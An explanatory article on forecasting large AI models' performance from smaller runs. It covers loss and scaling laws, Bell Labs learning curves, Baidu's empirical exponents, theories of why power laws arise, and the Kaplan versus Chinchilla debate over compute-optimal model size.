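# Predicting Whether Larger AI Systems Will Keep Improving

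## What it means to predict a larger model

AI developers often estimate how well a large model will perform by training smaller ones, fitting a curve to their results and extending it to the large model's size. Researchers at Bell Labs were doing something similar in 1993. Today the practice matters most for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next.

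A developer has to reserve chips, gather data and settle on a design before a training run starts, but finds out how well the model performs only after spending the money. The sums are large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the computing commitments of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, at roughly $800 billion, though that figure covers all the company's computing, not just one training run.

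Developers can't afford to repeat a very large training run to find the best settings. There are many of these, such as how far to adjust the model at each step, and searching through them again at every size would be too expensive. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) shows why small trials can mislead. It compares optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model during training, on models of 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The advantage of one optimizer, Muon, over the standard choice shrank as the models grew, while the advantage of the paper's own optimizer held up or increased.

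### Scale, loss and benchmark scores

Researchers use "scale" to refer to a model's parameters, training tokens and compute together. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts little by little to improve its predictions. Tokens are words or fragments of words, the units in which developers count text. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), used in training.

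A simple approximation connects them. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived it for the transformer, the standard design for language models. To process one token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much, or 4 operations. Hence:

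compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Pythia-12B, an openly available model, has 12 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹), or 2.16 × 10²² FLOP. The rule suits dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the calculation includes only the active parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the computation that grows with the length of the passage a model reads at once, because it was small in the models they studied.

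The usual measure of success in training is cross-entropy loss. The model is given text it has not seen before and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, and the loss is the average penalty. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the penalty is 0.69; at one tenth, it is 2.30. A model that has learned nothing and gives equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257 has a loss of 10.82.

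Some developers report perplexity instead, which is the number e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.30 corresponds to a perplexity of about 10, the same uncertainty as choosing among ten equally likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing rival developers' models. Such comparisons require the same test text and an adjustment for how each model divides text into tokens, since both affect perplexity.

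Users care about loss only indirectly. They want to know whether a model can do tasks such as answering medical questions or repairing a program. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The most common score is accuracy, the share of tasks the model gets right. Accuracy is easier to interpret than loss but often less informative about small models. On a test with four options per question, a model that knows nothing gets about 25%, and a series of small models may all score near that level even though loss falls steadily from one model to the next. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits its curves only to runs that scored at least 5 percentage points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy to help.

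### Power laws and irreducible loss

When researchers plot loss against compute on logarithmic axes, the points often lie close to a straight line. Such a line means that loss varies as a fixed power of compute, a relation called a power law, and the slope of the line is the exponent. Multiplying compute by ten then changes the loss by the same proportion at any starting point, so the improvement between two small training runs helps predict the improvement between two large ones.

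The line has to bend eventually. Text is partly unpredictable, and even a perfect predictor would often be unsure of the next word. Researchers call the loss that would remain at any scale the irreducible loss, and everything above it the reducible loss. A common formula applies the power law to the reducible part alone:

loss = E + k × compute^(−a)

Here E is the irreducible loss, while k and the exponent a are constants. A fitted formula of this kind is called a scaling law. Nobody can observe E directly. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), for instance, estimated E together with the other constants and then subtracted it from each measured loss to get the reducible loss.

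### How a predictable trend can be expensive

If a is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a fall of 11%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, a little over a million, because (2²⁰)^(−0.05) = 1/2. The total loss falls by a smaller percentage. If a model has a loss of 2.5, of which 1.5 is irreducible, ten times the compute brings it down to 2.39, a fall of about 4%. A developer with full confidence in this law would know how much a tenfold budget would lower the loss, and might reasonably decide that the improvement isn't worth the money.

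*The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, calls this combination "poor but predictable scaling". It estimates that compute increased about 70 times from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-3, and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. With an exponent of 0.05, each step would cut the loss by about 19%. Yet GPT-3 wrote visibly better text than GPT-2. The essay argues that AI companies were enthusiastic because they could spend much more, and because the value of a better model may rise much faster than its technical scores. A small fall in loss can be worth a lot of money, but the exponent can't be used to estimate how much.

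Kaplan and colleagues obtained the exponent of 0.05 by fitting the total loss, with no E in the formula. Fits that include E give larger exponents. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) lists 0.155 to 0.178 for Chinchilla, a 2022 study by Google's laboratory DeepMind. At those values, ten times the compute removes 30% to 34% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 50 to 90 times the compute. The million-fold figure is therefore an illustration, and it overstates the compute needed to halve reducible loss in real language models.

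Much of the gap between the two exponents can arise from the choice of formula. For example, if a series of models had a loss of exactly 1.5 + compute^(−0.15), with the compute of the smallest run as the unit, a researcher who left out E and drew a straight line through the losses at 1 and 100 would get an exponent of 0.048. Differences in how the two teams counted parameters account for some of the rest of the gap.

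| Compute | True loss | Straight-line estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 2.21 | 2.24 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10,000 | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.63 | 1.28 |

The two columns differ by at most 0.03 up to 100. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by about 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random starting point, so the mistake might not show up in a handful of small runs. At 10,000 the estimate is too low by 0.15. At a million it is below the irreducible loss, which is impossible.

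Real models show the same sensitivity. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted six Pythia models with and without E. Including or omitting E changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and the mean squared error of the fit by almost a factor of ten.

### Loss, capabilities and the decision to keep scaling

Claims that "scaling works" or that it "has stopped" can be about whether loss will keep falling as scale increases, whether particular capabilities will improve, or whether developers will be able and willing to keep building larger models. These questions can have different answers.

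A scaling law predicts a larger model's loss more directly than its capabilities. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that smooth progress in loss might hide abrupt changes in what models can do, much as smooth economic growth doesn't show which technologies produced it. Other researchers later described "emergent" abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models.

Training after the text-prediction stage further weakens the connection between a model's loss and its capabilities. Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models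 with the same pretraining loss can therefore differ a good deal in what they can do for a user.

Whether developers keep scaling depends on money, data, electricity and expected returns. A curve of loss against compute doesn't show how much compute they will use.

Graphs with dates on that axis mix these questions together. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. More compute, better training methods or training data closer to the test code could each have caused the faster fall, and the slope against time would be the same. The slope measures OpenAI's rate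 of progress, but it can't by itself show what a tenfold increase in compute would do.

Since the work at Bell Labs, most predictions from small models have been about loss or capabilities. People also use these predictions to argue about whether companies will keep scaling, but they need other evidence as well.

### Later fits and advance predictions

Interpolation means estimating a result within the range already measured, and extrapolation means estimating one beyond it. In the table above, the straight line interpolates well but extrapolates badly. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) treats extrapolation as the main practical use of a scaling law. In one of its tests, formulas were judged on roughly the tenth of runs that used the most compute, which had been left out of the fit. *Skaling* (2026) reports separate errors for interpolation, for larger models, for more training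 data, and for seven runs far beyond the fitted range in both model size and data.

The extrapolation factor is the scale of the predicted model divided by that of the largest model used to make the prediction. Anyone reporting it has to specify the measure of scale, because a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the training tokens takes a hundred times the compute to train.

A prediction can fail even over a small increase in scale if the larger run differs in kind. Bryant and Liu stress that a fit holds for one family of designs, one source of data and one training recipe. A change in any of these can shift the curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends inspecting the errors of a fit for patterns, since systematic errors may mean that the formula does not account for a change of regime or an effect of the data mixture.

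It also matters when the researchers settled on their prediction. A curve drawn after all the results are in may describe them well without having predicted any of them. Researchers who had already seen the results could choose among formulas and discard runs that didn't fit, even without intending to mislead anyone.

Keeping the largest models out of the fit is a partial remedy. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tried to predict how often Pythia-12B, an existing model, solves problems, using results from models with less compute. The forecasts were useful as long as the largest of those models had at least about a hundredth of Pythia-12B's compute. The benchmark study that dropped near-chance scores used a similar test, and its average error was below 3 percentage points for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit. Such tests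 can expose a bad formula, but the answer is still available to researchers while they choose their method.

In an advance prediction, forecasters fix the number before anyone has measured the larger system, so the measurement cannot have influenced it. Publishing the prediction at that point is better still, because outsiders then do not have to take the forecasters' word that it came first.

To judge a prediction, a reader needs to know what the researchers measured on small systems, what they predicted for the large one, how far they extrapolated, when they fixed the prediction, and how the large system performed. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models that analyse particle collisions, reports all five. The researchers measured pretraining loss for 136 combinations of compute budget and model size, using at most 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per run. They then predicted the loss of five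 larger models, extrapolating by a factor of up to 113 in compute. They trained the five models after making the fit, and every prediction was within one percent of the measured loss.

That is a good result, although it concerns only loss, and the largest of the five models used less than a sixtieth of Pythia-12B's compute. A one percent error can also be larger than it sounds. In the last row of the table, the true loss is 1.63, but further scaling could remove only 0.13 of it, so an error of one percent in the total is about 13% of the reducible part.

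## Predicting error from small training sets at Bell Labs and Baidu

In the early 1990s, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories were building neural networks to read handwritten digits. Training one network on their full database could take three weeks, and they could think of far more designs than they had computer time to try. *Learning Curves* (Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, 1993) proposed training each candidate on a few small samples of the data and extrapolating its error to the full database. A learning curve is a plot of a model's error against the number of examples it learned from. The network stayed the same size, so the method predicted only the effect of more data.

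### Finding the limit from two errors

The method relies on two measurements. Test error is the share of mistakes a network makes on examples it has never seen, and training error is the share it makes on the examples it learned from. A network with few examples can fit nearly all of them, so its training error is low and its test error is high. As the examples accumulate, training error rises, test error falls, and the two approach a common limit. For a training set of l examples, Cortes and colleagues modelled them as:

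test error = a + b/l^α

training error = a − c/l^β

Here a is the common limit, b and c set how far each error starts from it, and the exponents α and β set how fast each error approaches it. The limit resembles the irreducible loss E, but it also includes mistakes that this network would make no matter how much data it had.

The team then made two simplifying assumptions: that the exponents are equal (α = β) and that the amplitudes are equal (b = c). Adding and subtracting the formulas now gives:

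test error + training error = 2a

test error − training error = 2b/l^α

On logarithmic axes, the sum and the difference are both straight lines. The sum is horizontal because it doesn't depend on l. The logarithm of the difference is log(2b) − α log(l), so its line has slope −α.

Assuming equal amplitudes only simplifies the algebra. If b and c are unequal, the gap between the two errors is (b + c)/l^α, which is still a straight line on log-log axes, and a weighted sum of the errors stays constant. The equal exponents matter more, because a mixture of two different powers would plot as a curve.

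The procedure has four steps:

1. Measure test and training error at several intermediate training-set sizes.
2. Plot the logarithms of their sum and difference against the logarithm of the size.
3. Fit the two straight lines and read off a, b and α.
4. Use these values to extend the learning curves to the full database.

Two invented classifiers, A and B, show how this works.

| Training examples | A, test error | A, training error | B, test error | B, training error |
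|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12% | 4% | 13% | 1% |
| 4,000 | 10% | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| 16,000 | 9% | 7% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| 64,000 | 8.5% | 7.5% | 7.75% | 6.25% |

A's two errors always add up to 16%, so its limit is 8%. The gap between the errors halves, from 8 points to 4, when the data quadruple, so α is 0.5. A researcher with only the first two rows could calculate that at 64,000 examples the gap would be 1 point and the test error 8.5%.

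Training error approaches the same limit as test error, but from below, so it helps locate the limit while both errors are still far from it. Test error alone would give a much weaker estimate, for the same reason that leaving E out of a scaling law can go unnoticed in small runs.

### The test on LeNet

Cortes and colleagues first tried the method on simple classifiers that separated the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They used at most 2,560 examples to extrapolate to about six times as many, and the predicted curves closely matched the measured ones. Classifiers this simple are inadequate for many practical tasks, so the team moved on to networks with several layers.

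The most demanding test compared LeNet, an existing digit-reading network, with a new version that had more feature maps (groups of units that detect the same pattern across an image). After training on up to 12,000 of the database's 60,000 digits, the team could already see that the new network would do better, but they wanted to know by how much before committing three weeks to it. They extrapolated from three training-set sizes and predicted that its test error after training on all 60,000 digits would be less than half of LeNet's. They then trained it on the full database, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction.

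The team says it made this prediction in advance, although it published the prediction and the result together. The prediction extrapolated by a factor of five in data. It drew on only three training-set sizes, but each supplied two errors, giving six measurements for three unknowns. The evidence is still thin, because it comes from one large network and the paper shows the agreement on a graph without stating the predicted and measured values.

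### Learning curves that cross

Training every candidate on the same small sample and keeping the best can select the wrong one. In the table, it would mean choosing A at 1,000 examples, although B is better at 64,000. Cortes and colleagues warned of this mistake using the curves of three classifiers, where the best one at 10,000 examples would be the wrong choice if the full database held more than 15,000. Their method avoids the mistake by comparing whole curves. B's errors in the first two rows add up to 14%, which puts its limit at 7%, one percentage point below A's.

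Learning curves often cross. *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a review of the field by Viering and Loog (2021), describes a comparison of logistic regression, a simple method, with decision trees, a more flexible one. The curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with logistic regression better on small samples and trees better on large ones. More pairs might have crossed if the datasets had been larger.

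Extrapolation also assumes that a curve keeps its shape. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) examined a large database of learning curves for various learning algorithms. About 14% of the curves were significantly irregular, meaning that error sometimes rose with more data or that improvement didn't slow down steadily. These irregularities made it considerably harder to fit curves and choose between models.

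### Four domains at Baidu

The Bell Labs experiments concerned digits. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu looked for the same regularity in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Their experiments used about 50 years of processing time on graphics chips (GPUs), spread over many machines.

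For each domain, the Baidu researchers reproduced a leading model, shuffled its training data and cut out subsets that roughly doubled in size, starting in some cases from a thousandth of the data or less. At each size they searched for the number of parameters and the training settings that gave the lowest error on a fixed set of held-out examples, then plotted the best result. Their models grew with the data, whereas Bell Labs had kept the network fixed.

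In translation, the error of a model with a fixed 17 million parameters fell with an exponent of −0.360 as the training set grew, but levelled off as the model ran out of capacity. When the team chose the best model for each training set size, the power law continued for longer, with a much shallower exponent of −0.128.

| Task | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, by word | −0.066 | about 36,000 times |
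| Language modelling, by character | −0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | about 225 times |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | about 10 times |
| Image classification | −0.309 | about 9 times |
| Most earlier theory | −0.5 or −1 | 4 times or 2 times |

The last column follows from the exponents, assuming the power law continues that far. For language, the power law must eventually end because the loss cannot fall below its irreducible level.

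The theoretical value of −0.5 also applies to estimating a coin's bias by counting heads, where halving the typical error takes four times as many tosses. Similar reasoning gives −0.5 or −1 for many models with a fixed, finite number of parameters. Baidu's exponents mostly fell between −0.07 and −0.35, and Hestness and colleagues knew of no theory that explained them. The exponent also depended on the scoring rule. It was −0.488 for the image models when a right answer anywhere in their top five guesses counted as correct.

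### Better designs and the same slope

Within each domain, changing the model's design moved the curve up or down but barely affected its slope. Two quite different speech recognisers both had exponents of about −0.30. In word-level language modelling, two kinds of recurrent network, which read text one word at a time, had nearly identical exponents. Switching the character models to another optimizer lowered their loss by about 5% at every size.

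If this were always true, the Bell Labs warning would matter much less. Two power laws with the same exponent are parallel lines on logarithmic axes, so they never cross, and the design that does better on a small dataset also does better on a large one. Hestness and colleagues therefore suggested that researchers could explore designs on small datasets, provided these were large enough for error to follow the power law.

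Later evidence supports them on many modifications but not on the most important one, the switch to transformers from LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that Baidu had used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured reducible loss against compute and found exponents of −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Undoing four later improvements to the transformer changed its exponent only to −0.089.

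A researcher who tested the two designs at one small size would therefore have underestimated the transformer's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues used small models, with at most 29 million parameters, and acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. Still, Baidu's finding seems to be a much better guide to adjusting a design than to replacing it.

### Three regions of a learning curve

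Hestness and colleagues divided a typical learning curve into three regions. In the small-data region, the model does little better than guessing. Their image models, which had to choose among 1,000 categories, stayed at that level until they had roughly 25 images per category. In the power-law region, error falls along a straight line on logarithmic axes. In the irreducible-error region, the curve flattens because more data no longer reduces the error.

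A forecast needs measurements from the power-law region, which isn't always easy to recognise. A badly tuned model can stay at the guessing level even when it has enough data to do better. At the other end of the curve, the team reached the irreducible region only on toy problems, so their measurements don't show where error would level off on a real task.

The Baidu researchers fitted their curves to completed runs rather than predicting results in advance, and the fitting involved some judgement. When the language models' error drifted above the fitted line on larger datasets, the researchers attributed this to poor settings and searched for better ones, which usually closed much of the gap. This was sensible engineering, but it makes the power law harder to refute.

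Viering and Loog object that the team did not try other formulas or report how well the power law fitted. Other formulas sometimes fit better. In one study of decision trees that they review, at least one standard formula fitted well on 86 of 121 datasets. An exponential curve was the best fit on 64 of these and a power law on 13, though the study judged only how well the curves fitted points already measured. Viering and Loog regard the power law as only a good candidate.

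### Data and model size in one formula

Baidu's method had a practical drawback. To find the best model for a large dataset, the team had to search among large models, which is the expense that prediction is meant to avoid. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, instead fixed a rule for enlarging the model, left all other settings alone, and described the error with one formula:

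error ≈ A/(examples)^α + B/(parameters)^β + C

The first term is the error due to limited data, the second is the error due to limited model size, and C is the error that would remain if both were unlimited. When the model is too small, the second term dominates and more data hardly helps, and a larger model likewise hardly helps when there is too little data. The full version also levels off at the error of random guessing for very small models trained on very little data.

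To test the formula, the team fitted it to models with up to a sixteenth of the full number of parameters, trained on up to an eighth of the data. They then predicted the error for every larger combination of model and dataset size. On average, the predictions were off by 4.5% of the measured error for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and by 0.5% for WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The largest combination took about 128 times the compute of the largest one used in the fit, assuming the same number of passes through the data.

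This is a much longer extrapolation than the one at Bell Labs, although the team tested it only on results held back from the fit. Keeping the settings fixed also has a drawback, because settings that suit a small model may not suit a large one. OpenAI and DeepMind later fitted similar formulas to language models, relating loss to parameters, data and compute.

### Why rare cases could produce a power law

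None of these experiments explains why error should follow a power law, or why the exponents are so small. One possible reason is that the world contains many rare things, which a learner encounters slowly. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) turns this idea into what is probably the simplest model that produces such curves.

Suppose each example has a single feature, such as a word, and the learner must give the label that goes with it. The learner only memorises. If it has seen the word before, it recalls the label, and if the word is new, it makes an error. Let word i turn up with probability θᵢ. The chance that it has not appeared in n examples is (1 − θᵢ)^n, and the chance that it comes up next is θᵢ. Multiplying these and adding over all words gives the expected error:

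error after n examples = Σ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)^n

The shape of the curve now depends only on how common the different words are. If there are m equally common words, the error is (1 − 1/m)^n, or roughly e^(−n/m), which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law.

Real words are very unequal. A few are extremely common and a long tail are rare, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Suppose the frequency of a word falls with its rank in the frequency table as rank^(−(1+s)), for some positive number s. The power law then follows in three steps:

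1. After n examples the learner has met most words with a frequency above 1/n and few of those well below it. The boundary lies at a rank of about n^(1/(1+s)).
2. The remaining errors come mostly from words beyond that rank. Their combined frequency shrinks as rank^(−s).
3. Putting the boundary rank into this expression gives an error proportional to n^(−s/(1+s)).

If s is 1, the exponent is −0.5, and quadrupling the data halves the error. If s is 0.1, the exponent is −1/11, or about −0.09, and halving the error takes 2,048 (2¹¹) times as much data. Baidu's range of −0.07 to −0.35 would require s to be between about 0.08 and 0.54. The exponent is therefore close to zero when rare items make up a large share of the total frequency.

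Hutter also tried the model on the first 20,469 words of a book. The learning curve roughly followed a power law at first, then fell faster because the sample contained a finite number of different words and the learner eventually ran out of new ones.

The model omits most of what makes neural networks useful. Its learner can't generalise, so learning about "cat" doesn't help it with "kitten". The model also has no parameter count or compute budget, so it can't explain why larger networks do better. Hutter calls it "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning, but maintains that it captures a true reason for the power laws in data. He leaves open whether the link between s and the exponent holds outside the model.

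A power-law curve can't settle the matter either, since other causes produce the same shape. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) derives the same relation between word frequencies and the exponent from a general model of how people, organisations and machines gain experience, and shows that three different mechanisms generate curves of indistinguishable shape.

Predicting the exponent for a real network is a stronger test of a theory. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) did this for language models using a different mechanism. Words far apart in a text are only weakly related, and a model needs a lot of data to distinguish a weak relation from chance. More data therefore lets the model use words further back, which improves its prediction of the next word.

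Suppose the relation between two words weakens with the distance between them as distance^(−r). Chance fluctuations shrink with the square root of the number of training tokens, so the furthest distance at which the model can detect a relation grows as tokens^(1/(2r)). If the remaining uncertainty about the next word falls as distance^(−u), the reducible loss falls as tokens^(−u/(2r)). Cagnetta and colleagues measured r and u for a collection of simple stories and for Wikipedia articles. Without any fitted constants, the predicted slopes closely matched the slopes of the loss curves of small transformers trained on the same text.

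They had to estimate u from the losses of trained models, because counting every long sequence of words directly is infeasible. Their theory also applies only where data are the limiting factor, so it doesn't explain the gains from adding parameters.

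## Predicting loss at OpenAI and DeepMind

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must train a larger model on less text. Researchers at OpenAI estimated the best split between parameters and tokens in 2020, and researchers at DeepMind did so again in 2022. Both groups extrapolated power laws from smaller models, but they gave developers conflicting advice. DeepMind's advice has held up better, although its best-known formula contained mistakes.

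### OpenAI's power laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers on WebText2, a collection of about 20 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The parameter counts excluded the embeddings, the table that converts each token into a list of numbers. Changing the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 shifted the loss by only a few percent, so the team described each model by its parameter count alone.

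Three formulas summarise the results. Each applies when only one resource is in short supply:

few parameters: loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / parameters)^0.076

little data: loss = (5.4 × 10¹³ / tokens)^0.095

little compute: loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ / compute)^0.050

The last formula measures compute in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95, and doubling the data multiplies it by 0.94.

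The compute formula assumes that the developer has chosen the best model size for the budget. To find that size, the team used another formula, which describes how loss falls during training:

loss = (6.5 × 10¹³ / parameters)^0.077 + (2,100 / steps)^0.76

A step is one adjustment of the parameters after the model has processed a batch of text. The second term shrinks quickly as the number of steps grows. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained for 10,000 steps, training for ten times as many steps lowers the loss by about 0.25, while making the model ten times larger, for the same extra compute, lowers it by about 0.38. A second tenfold increase in steps lowers the loss by only about 0.04 more, compared with about 0.32 for a second tenfold increase in size.

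Kaplan and colleagues therefore advised developers to put most new compute into model size, writing that "big models may be more important than big data." They found that the best number of parameters grows as compute^0.73 and the number of tokens as compute^0.27. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as much text. They also recommended stopping training early, when the loss is still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach.

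This advice is for limited compute, where the main consideration in OpenAI's experiments was that larger models learned more from each token and so needed less text to reach a given loss. The first two formulas describe what happens when one resource is scarce and the other is plentiful. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the advice and the formulas seem to conflict, because the exponent for data is larger than the one for parameters, but they apply to different situations.

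### GPT-3 continues the trend

OpenAI followed this advice with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was its largest model by far. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, reports on eight models of 125 million parameters and up, each trained on 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 thus had fewer than two training tokens per parameter. The loss kept to the earlier power law over another hundredfold increase in compute, with only small deviations. The paper's graph gives the trend as:

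loss = 2.57 × compute^(−0.048)

By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, training GPT-3 took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 3,650 petaflop/s-days. The trend gives a loss of 1.73 for that much compute, and the compute formula of Kaplan and colleagues gives 1.76. OpenAI published that formula in January 2020 and the GPT-3 results in May, so an outsider could have calculated a predicted loss in advance. The agreement is impressive for a model with over 100 times the parameters of any in the first study, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because GPT-3 learned from a broader mixture of text than WebText2.

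GPT-3's results confirmed that loss would keep falling, but they did not test the advice about model size. The losses of a series of models can lie close to a straight line even if every model is too large for its training data.

While researchers argued about GPT-3's abilities, other developers copied its approach. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters but was trained on only 270 billion tokens. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on Gopher, contained a warning sign. On many test texts, loss followed a power law for models of 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, but Gopher's loss deviated noticeably from it. The paper suggested that either Gopher needed more training or the power law broke down at that size.

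### DeepMind's three methods

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, returned to the question with more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

1. **Training curves.** They trained each size of model four times, for different lengths of time. At each of 1,500 levels of compute they identified the run with the lowest loss, noted its size and number of tokens, and fitted power laws to these winners.
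2. **Fixed budgets.** They chose nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and spent each one on models of many sizes. Small models had too few parameters and large ones had too little data, so a plot of loss against size formed a valley. They fitted a parabola to each valley to find the best size, then a power law to the nine best sizes. Researchers call this the IsoFLOP method.
3. **One formula.** They fitted the final losses of all these runs with a formula in parameters and tokens, and calculated the best split from it.

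| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| One formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |

With an exponent of 0.5, a model trained with ten times the compute should have about 3.2 times as many parameters and train on 3.2 times as many tokens. The difference from OpenAI's advice is modest at small scale but grows with compute. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that, at 10²¹ FLOP, the best model would have 4.68 billion parameters according to the OpenAI study and 2.86 billion according to their own. Extending these figures by their exponents to Gopher's compute budget, which was 576 times larger, gives about 480 billion and 69 billion parameters, so the ratio between them grows from 1.6 to about 7.

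The DeepMind team tested the two recommendations at 10²¹ FLOP by training models of 4.74 billion and 2.80 billion parameters with the same batch size, peak learning rate and proportions. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

### Working through the Chinchilla formula

The formula from the third method has the same form as the one that Rosenfeld and colleagues had used for images and text:

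loss = 1.69 + 406.4/parameters^0.34 + 410.7/tokens^0.28

Its terms are the irreducible loss, a size penalty and a data penalty. To test their conclusions, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla on about the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The formula gives these losses for the two models:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
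| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Irreducible loss | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Size penalty | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data penalty | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla gives up 0.03 by being smaller and gains almost 0.09 from the extra text.

The formula also determines the best split. Suppose a developer makes a model 1% larger and, to stay within budget, trains it on 1% fewer tokens. The size penalty falls by 0.34% and the data penalty rises by 0.28%. At the best split these changes cancel out:

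0.34 × size penalty = 0.28 × data penalty

For Gopher, the left side is 0.018 and the right side is 0.070, so the model was far too large for its data. The same condition produces the exponents in the earlier table. If the size penalty falls as parameters^(−α) and the data penalty as tokens^(−β), the best number of parameters grows as compute^(β/(α+β)). If α and β were equal, that exponent would be 0.5.

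### Chinchilla against Gopher

The three methods put the best model size for Gopher's compute budget at between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The team chose the top of that range, partly for computing efficiency and partly because of the supply of data. The team says it made the prediction before training Chinchilla, though it published the two together. The prediction was a long extrapolation, since Gopher's compute was about 190 times the largest budget in the second method.

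Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost every test. Its loss was lower on all 19 parts of the Pile, a varied collection of text. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% and did worse in only four subjects. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench benchmark, it averaged 65.1% against 54.4%. A predicted difference of 3% in loss thus went with much larger differences in test scores. Chinchilla also took less computation to run, because it had a quarter of the parameters.

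The comparison is less controlled than the one at 10²¹ FLOP. Chinchilla's training used a newer optimizer, AdamW, and kept a more precise copy of the parameters. It also used a slightly different tokenizer and mixture of text. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, the new optimizer and extra precision clearly lowered the loss by themselves, so they probably account for some of Chinchilla's advantage. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that because Chinchilla trained on more text, that text may have included more of the test passages, which would make its loss misleadingly low.

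A single pair of large models can show that Gopher was too big, but not that 70 billion parameters was the best choice. A model with 50 or 100 billion might have done as well. Kaplan and colleagues had found that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Developers therefore don't have to find the exact optimum, but it is also hard to measure, since small errors in measured loss can greatly change the estimate.

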